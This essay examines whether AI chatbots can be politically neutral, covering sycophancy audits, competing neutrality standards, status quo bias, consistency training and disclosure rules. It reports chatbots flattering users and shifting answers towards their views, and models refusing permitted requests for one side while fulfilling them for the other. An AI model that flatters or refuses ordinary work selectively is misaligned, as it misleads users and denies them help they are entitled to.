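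An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is very small. On a bell curve, it would move an answer from the middle to about the 54th percentile, and on the judges' scale it is less than a tenth of a point. Few users would notice it in a single answer. The researchers call their analysis preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

The audit could also have missed some personalisation. Even with memory off, a chatbot can often see the user's full name and approximate location, so the answers used as a baseline may already have been personalised. On the other hand, a shift towards the user's side isn't always flattery. If ChatGPT remembers that someone works in a steel mill, it may focus on steel jobs in an answer about tariffs because they are relevant to that person.

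ChatGPT had been showing ads for almost nine months by then, but nobody ran the same audit before the ads started, so the result can't show whether they made any difference. A team at MIT is also studying how chatbots' answers about elections vary between users. Its members told Hsu that it was too early for definitive conclusions about systematic bias (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

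### Reasons to resist flattery

People who pay for a chatbot often need it to be right. A firm that uses one to check contracts loses money if the chatbot praises a bad clause, and may switch to a competitor. This gives chatbot companies a reason to train for accuracy, and free users may benefit if they get the same models. But a company can give its free product a different system prompt, so the benefit isn't guaranteed.

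Companies have also reported efforts to reduce sycophancy. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behavioural problems block a release, even when users in trials liked the new version. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 to 85 percent lower on sycophancy than the model before it. These are the companies' own promises and measurements. Still, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025, so current chatbots may well flatter less.

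In Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree*, Lena Slachmuijlder calls reinforcing users' beliefs "a retention strategy", though OpenAI's account of GPT-4o fits an accident better than a strategy. The article cites a Collective Intelligence Project survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which 77 percent wanted AI to do better at offering alternative viewpoints and corrections. The survey alone isn't very reassuring, because people also say they don't want the angry political posts in their feeds, and platforms that rank by clicks show them anyway.

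Chatbots can disagree with people and do some good. Timon Hruschka and Markus Appel ran two experiments in which 1,035 American adults discussed with a chatbot a political position they held strongly, on gun regulation, Ukraine, energy or the budget deficit. The chatbot always challenged their position. One version was blunt, another hedged and acknowledged the participant's view, and a third also paraphrased what participants said and asked questions.

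People who talked to the third version ended up with less extreme opinions and warmer feelings towards those who disagreed with them. They were also more willing to discuss the issue with a human opponent afterwards. They knew they were talking to an AI, so the effect didn't depend on deceiving them.

Brady and Finkel accept that chatbots can do this, but they reply that such results come from chatbots researchers built to challenge people, while a company that sells attention has reason to build agreeable ones. The experiments can't settle whether they are right, because the participants didn't choose their chatbot. A better test would be to offer people both a chatbot that listens and disagrees and an agreeable one, then see which they were still using a month later.

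### Signs that a chatbot has become engagement-driven

Carrying ads isn't enough to make a chatbot engagement-driven, and neither is an occasional flattering answer. These observations would be much stronger evidence:

- A company rewards session length or return visits in training, or makes them targets for its product teams. OpenAI already looks at "usage patterns" when it tries out a new model, but that is also how it would notice a fault.
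- A company keeps an update that increases use after its own tests have shown that the update makes the chatbot more sycophantic.
- The free version with ads flatters people more than the paid version of the same model, or more often ends its answers with a hook to keep them talking.
- Repeats of the Princeton audit find that answers move further towards the user's party each year, especially for people who see ads.

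Outsiders can test the last two. The first two depend on internal documents, which usually become public only through lawsuits, regulators or leaks.

The rollout of ChatGPT's ads also offers a natural experiment, because they reached more than 80 countries in stages, much as Facebook once reached American colleges. Researchers could compare ChatGPT's answers in countries that already had ads with its answers in countries that did not yet have them. This would reveal changes that OpenAI made only where it sold ads, but it would miss changes to a model used everywhere. To detect those, researchers would have to track sycophancy in several companies' chatbots for years and see whether it rises with the companies' dependence on advertising.

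## Can a chatbot be neutral?

A chatbot can't be completely neutral, partly because people who ask for neutrality want different things. Even a company that never flattered its users would have to decide what counts as a fair answer about the minimum wage. It could give each side equal space, follow the economists, or aim for the average voter's view. These standards are all reasonable, but they can lead to different answers. Still, one chatbot can be more neutral than another, and developers have several ways to reduce a slant.

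### Why perfect neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no chatbot can fully achieve it. Any answer leaves things out. An answer about the minimum wage could cover pay, jobs, prices, small firms and welfare spending, but it can't cover them all at full length, and one has to come first.

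A chatbot's order and wording can slant an answer even when the facts stay the same. "A higher minimum wage would eliminate some jobs, but it would raise millions of people's pay" gives a better impression of the policy than the same two facts in reverse order. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example about a politician's speech. It calls this kind of slant covert political bias, because each sentence is defensible and the pattern shows up only when someone compares many answers.

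Refusing to answer doesn't make a chatbot neutral. Fisher and colleagues argue that inaction tends to favour the stronger side, so a chatbot that won't discuss the minimum wage may help whichever campaign can afford more advertising. A refusal can also stop members of a minority from learning their rights. And a chatbot that refuses one side more often than the other is slanted.

They also argue that the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some political movements reject, and that the centre isn't neutral because moderates hold a political position too. They add that the model picks up opinions from its training documents and raters, and that a chatbot that is balanced on average can still give one user a one-sided answer because it picks its words partly at random. They also point out that even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score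 zero on its own bias test.

Some of these arguments are weaker than others. A chatbot can explain a dispute without recommending the moderate position, so the argument about moderates matters only if neutrality means endorsing the middle. A commitment to tolerance doesn't obviously help either side of the minimum wage debate. The argument about selection is the hardest to answer, because it applies to every reply, however carefully developers trained the model.

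### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher and colleagues think developers should still aim for neutrality. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A chatbot that gives three arguments for a higher minimum wage and three against is more neutral than one that gives six for and none against, even if people would disagree about which three to include.

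The reply is most convincing when different standards agree. If one chatbot does at least as well as another by every standard, and better by at least one, it is more neutral no matter how much weight each standard deserves. Google's chatbots did better than OpenAI's in Anthropic's paired prompts, in the American public's ratings and in the Washington Post's count of one-sided answers, so we can call them more neutral on those tests without settling the philosophical debate about neutrality.

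But in the Swedish election study, ChatGPT wrote more neutral texts than Gemini. When two standards rank chatbots differently, someone has to decide which standard matters more, and that decision can itself be political.

Another reply is to ask for neutral reasons instead of neutral results. A company could adopt rules that both sides accept, such as checking every statistic, even if the answers help one side more often. A referee who applies the same rules to both teams isn't biased just because one team commits more fouls. This approach works well for questions of fact if both sides trust whoever does the checking.

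### One question, five standards

Suppose a country has a minimum wage of $10 an hour and is debating whether to raise it to $15. The best estimate is that the increase would raise pay for 3 million workers and eliminate 100,000 jobs, though the loss could be anywhere from almost none to 250,000. One party wants $15, the other wants to stay at $10, and the typical voter would choose $14. (These numbers are invented.) A user asks a chatbot whether the government should raise the minimum wage.

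The simplest standard is equal space, perhaps a hundred words for each party's case, which anyone can check by counting. But it requires a list of sides, and a list based on the two parties leaves out people who want a $20 minimum wage, no minimum wage, or to top up low pay through the tax system instead. Equal space also makes a strong argument and a weak one look alike.

A chatbot that follows experts would report economists' estimate of job losses and its range, since economists know more than most people about how many jobs are at risk. But their expertise can't settle whether higher pay for 3 million people is worth losing 100,000 jobs, because that depends on how much someone cares about each group. If most economists favoured the rise, a chatbot that repeated their verdict would be passing on their values along with their findings.

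The middle of public opinion is hard to locate. The typical voter wants a $14 minimum wage, but the midpoint between the parties is $12.50. Both figures would change after an election campaign or in another country, and neither measures how many jobs the increase would eliminate.

If the standard were equal help to each side, which Anthropic measures with paired prompts, the chatbot would write equally good essays for supporters and opponents. That standard is useful for people who want an essay, but it gives the chatbot no guidance on how to answer this user, who hasn't taken a side.

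The fifth standard is to give answers that readers on all sides call fair. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes a version called maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who approve should be the same on both sides. The paper compares this to Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy. The great advantage of maximum equal approval is that researchers can test it by asking people, much as Hall and his colleagues asked Americans to rate chatbots' slant.

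However, requiring equal percentages can have odd results. Suppose 70 percent of each side approves of an answer that leaves out the estimate of job losses. Adding the estimate raises approval to 72 percent among supporters of the rise and 88 percent among opponents. Both sides prefer the fuller answer, but the rule, applied strictly, would favor the shorter one because both sides approve of it equally.

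One could fix that by accepting unequal approval whenever approval rises on both sides. The case is harder if the estimate annoys supporters and their approval falls to 60 percent. By this standard, the chatbot would then be more neutral if it left out the estimate, even though the estimate is relevant. A standard based on agreement with experts would require the chatbot to include it.

### When balance misstates a fact

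Some disputes about the minimum wage have a correct answer. Suppose it has stayed at $10 for ten years while prices rose by 30 percent. It now buys what $7.69 bought ten years ago (10 divided by 1.3), so its value has fallen by 23 percent. If one party says that the minimum wage has kept its value and another says that it has lost value, a chatbot that gives both claims equal space misleads the reader.

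Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism". They also warn that the quality of available information may differ between political sides, so a chatbot required to balance them strictly might have to include misinformation.

A developer therefore has to sort questions into those that need a direct answer and those that need several views. Fisher and colleagues did this with American questions, choosing direct answers for how to vote and for rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a range of views for contested political opinions. GPT-4o answered the questions about rights directly 64.6 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on them 68.8 percent of the time and avoided the question another 16.7 percent.

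Those models are old, and GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own. The sorting is also debatable. The Declaration prohibits slavery, and few people want a balanced discussion of that. But it also says that everyone who works has a right to fair pay, enough for a family to live in dignity. A chatbot that simply agreed with that would be leaning towards supporting a higher minimum wage.

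### The middle depends on what already exists

A cautious answer may seem neutral while favouring existing policy. In October 2026, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović published evidence of this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*. They asked 11 models thousands of questions about cars, recipes, home heating and policy, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026).

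ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one policy question posed in two versions. In the first, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1 percent, and the chatbot says no. In the second, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it. The same chatbot says to keep it.

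The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, which combined four topics with three kinds of user and two phrasings. They ran each one with every whole-number trade-off from 1 to 100 percent, first as a new plan and then as an existing one. That made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. On average, the chatbots backed a plan about 70 percent of the time when it already existed and about 34 percent when it was new.

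ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of backing a plan were 7.5 times as high when it already existed. The two averages alone give a ratio of about 4.5 (odds of 70 to 30 versus 34 to 66). The higher figure probably comes from comparing each scenario with its counterpart. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2 percent of the variation, and two newer models showed the same pattern, so it seems widespread.

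Advice about recipes and home heating showed no clear bias towards the status quo. The turbine example also has a possible flaw, since "no" is the answer that keeps things as they are in both versions. A chatbot that tended to say "no" would give the same result. This is plausible, because PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models' answers to moral dilemmas depended on whether "yes" or "no" meant acting. The models in that study also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. The climate study used two phrasings for each scenario, which may have reduced the problem.

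People also tend to prefer the status quo. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023) describes an experiment in which a large sample of the public rated a town layout that favoured cycling and walking. Those who read that the layout was only planned rated it lower than those who read that it already existed. Chatbots may have learned this preference from human writing or from the people who rated their answers during training. The preference is partly sensible, because change causes problems of its own and people have made plans around the current rules.

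Even a sensible preference of this kind isn't neutral between left and right. If chatbots treat the minimum wage as they treated these policies, they would lean towards $10 in a country debating a rise from $10 to $15, and towards $15 in a country debating a cut from $15 to $10. Both answers would sound moderate, though one would please employers and the other trade unions. Paired prompts could miss this, since supporters and opponents within each country might get equally good help. To find the preference, a tester has to change which policy already exists and keep everything else the same.

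Wynes suggests a simple remedy for users, which is to ask the chatbot to make the case for doing something new.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues developed Political Consistency Training, a method to reduce covert bias. They began with 50 pairs of subjects that play similar roles on opposite sides of politics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. In one example, they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Islam and then Christianity. The model declined to attack Islam as a whole and offered to criticise particular laws and movements instead, but it wrote a long list of harms for Christianity.

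Each model received two scores. Sentiment Consistency measures whether the replies to both halves of a pair use similar framing, based on a list of 38 techniques such as cherry-picking. Helpfulness Consistency measures how directly the replies do what the user asked. A model that hedges about everything does well on the first and badly on the second, while one that writes whatever propaganda the user requests does the reverse.

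The training works in five steps:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a left-leaning and a right-leaning example answer for each topic.
2. The model in training writes its own answers.
3. Gemini rates each answer from 1, close to the left-leaning example, to 5, close to the right-leaning one. A 3 earns the highest reward.
4. Gemini also rates how helpful the answer is, and the software multiplies the two rewards.
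5. Training makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

Step 4 multiplies the rewards for balance and helpfulness, so an answer needs some of both to get any reward. Suppose each reward ranges from 0 to 1. A refusal might score 1 for balance and 0 for helpfulness, while an informative but openly partisan essay might score 0 and 1. Adding the rewards would give each answer 1 point, but multiplying them gives both 0. An answer that scores 0.8 on each gets 0.64. A second set of prompts in the same training run rewards only helpfulness.

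The researchers used about 1,000 prompts to train Qwen3-14B, a small downloadable model from Alibaba. The table compares it with larger models, in percent.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9 | 51.6 | 82 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5 | 95.1 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 | 91 |
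| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 78.8 | 82 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 53 |

The first two columns favor the trained model because the researchers used the same list of techniques to train and test it, although they used a different judge, GPT-5.5, for the test. The last column is a fairer check because Anthropic wrote those prompts for its own purposes. A small model's rise from 82 to 98 percent suggests that larger companies could reduce this kind of bias without spending much.

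Helpfulness Consistency is a misleading name, though. The researchers score each answer separately and average the scores, so full help for one side and none for the other would get the same score as partial help for both.

Simply instructing a model to be fair worked less well. When the team gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, the answers gained balance but lost about as much helpfulness.

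The method also depends on its examples, because it defines "balanced" as halfway between two answers written by Gemini. If answers could be placed on a scale from −10 on the left to +10 on the right, and Gemini's examples were at −4 and +8, the model would learn to aim for +2. The team compared examples from several models before choosing Gemini's, but did not test any written by people.

The training also moved Qwen's own policy preferences towards the centre. Phan and colleagues point out that the midpoint of an issue isn't necessarily what people would agree on. They suggest developers could instead aim for the recommendations of a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people study a question together. Neither target would remove a bias towards existing policies, which can help the left in one country and the right in another.

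### Showing several views, or letting users choose

A chatbot can present every reasonable view instead of looking for one balanced answer. Fisher and colleagues call this reasonable pluralism, a term from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought free societies will always contain conflicting but reasonable beliefs. If asked about the minimum wage, the chatbot would first identify the main positions, including those neither party holds. It would then explain each one in terms its supporters would accept and say which factual claims the evidence supports.

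Presenting several reasonable views makes an answer longer, and somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable. Chatbots may also miss the more unusual views, as they did in Kim and colleagues' comparison of essays.

A chatbot can also let users choose a perspective. The café owner from the earlier example could ask how a trade unionist would see the proposal, then how a small employer would. This gives people control and makes the slant obvious, because they chose it.

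Fisher and colleagues describe a more automatic version, in which the chatbot mirrors each user's politics. They call this reflective neutrality and count it as neutral because it treats every user's opinions with the same respect. This is a very loose use of the word, since a Democrat and a Republican would get different accounts of the same policy, and both might come away more certain of their views. It also conflicts directly with what the team calls uniform neutrality, or giving everyone the same answer.

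Another option is to accept that each chatbot has a slant and rely on variety, as readers do with newspapers. People would then need to use more than one chatbot and know which way each leans. Knowing this is hard because a chatbot may not lean the way its maker says it does. Gab advertises Arya as conservative, but in the Washington Post's test Arya often gave only left-leaning arguments.

### Disclosing the choices

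A company can also publish how it made its chatbot and let others judge. Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label", modelled on food labels. It would give separate ratings for a model's slant on economic and social issues, and describe its training data and the kinds of people who rated its answers. Each model would need several labels, because a chatbot that looks centrist in one country may not in another.

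Buyl and colleagues, who compared models from different parts of the world, also prefer disclosure of design choices to rules that enforce neutrality. This preference is reasonable because disclosure lets readers choose among standards like the five above. To enforce neutrality, a regulator must first make that choice for them, and a government can choose a standard that suits it.

Disclosing a chatbot's bias may not protect its users much. In the budget experiment that Fisher led, people who recognised the bias were swayed about as much as people who didn't. Disclosure is probably more useful to researchers, journalists and organisations that choose a chatbot for thousands of employees.

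### What the US government asks for

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

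In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must ask suppliers for information about the model and its limits, and for a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Although the order refers to neutrality, the guidance relies heavily on disclosure and doesn't set a political test that a model must pass.

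The order argues that ideology can make a model less accurate, and cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and America's founders. That failure was real and shows how a well-meant rule can produce false results. Supporters can also reasonably say that taxpayers of every party pay for the government's software, so it shouldn't favour one party.

Critics object that the order is itself partisan. Its main example of an ideology to keep out is diversity, equity and inclusion, a target of conservatives, and it includes no comparable example from the right. They also worry that companies will avoid answers that might offend the administration, because "ideological" is vague and a supplier could lose its contract. Brookings reports a related fear that companies' ties to the administration could affect how their models behave, and mentions Amazon's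 $40 million licence fee for a documentary about Melania Trump.

Fisher and colleagues, who wrote before the order, note that the First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as individuals', so the government may not be able to dictate how companies moderate that speech. The order avoids part of this difficulty by applying only to what the government buys.

The rule for developers covers only judgments they build in deliberately. Much of the slant described in earlier sections probably comes from training documents and raters without anyone intending it, so a company could truthfully say it had built in no such judgments.

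There is little sign that the order has changed the chatbots the public uses. Almost a year later, ChatGPT still leaned clearly left in the Washington Post's test, and Vice President Vance was still complaining about progressive bias in December 2026. The versions sold to the government may behave differently.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI promises objectivity by default. The February 2025 edition of its Model Spec contained two rules that Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* as "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Users could override both. The same edition barred models from helping with targeted manipulation of people's political views, so a user could ask for a one-sided essay but not for a covert campaign.

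The October 2026 edition keeps objectivity as the default and is based on five values for OpenAI's models: following what people intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency and acting with care. Honesty and human agency bear directly on political answers. According to Newsroom America, honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, adds that OpenAI promises to respect people's freedom to form their own opinions.

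This gives neutrality a purpose beyond balance. By this reasoning, an answer about the minimum wage should leave the user better able to decide, which is a reason to include the estimate of job losses even if some supporters of the rise dislike it. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". That is a good reason not to guess the café owner's politics and tailor the answer to them.

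The five values can still conflict. Mowshowitz considers the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. This complaint matters for politics, where some cases have no obvious answer. For example, a user might ask for the strongest argument against a higher minimum wage and plan to post it under a hundred false names.

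Anthropic wants Claude's answers not to reveal a political side. This goal most closely resembles the standard that all readers call an answer fair, and it has the same weakness. If one side treats a well-supported fact as a sign of partisanship, the surest way to hide one's politics is to leave the fact out. A professional who keeps quiet about personal opinions, as Anthropic wants Claude to do, would still mention it.

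xAI says that Grok should seek the truth. Truth is a good standard for whether the minimum wage has kept up with prices. It can't settle whether higher pay for 3 million people is worth 100,000 jobs, so on that question the three companies' promises lead to different answers. ChatGPT should set out the considerations unless the user asks for one side, Claude should do much the same and keep any opinion to itself, and Grok's instructions tell it to rely on its own "independent analysis".
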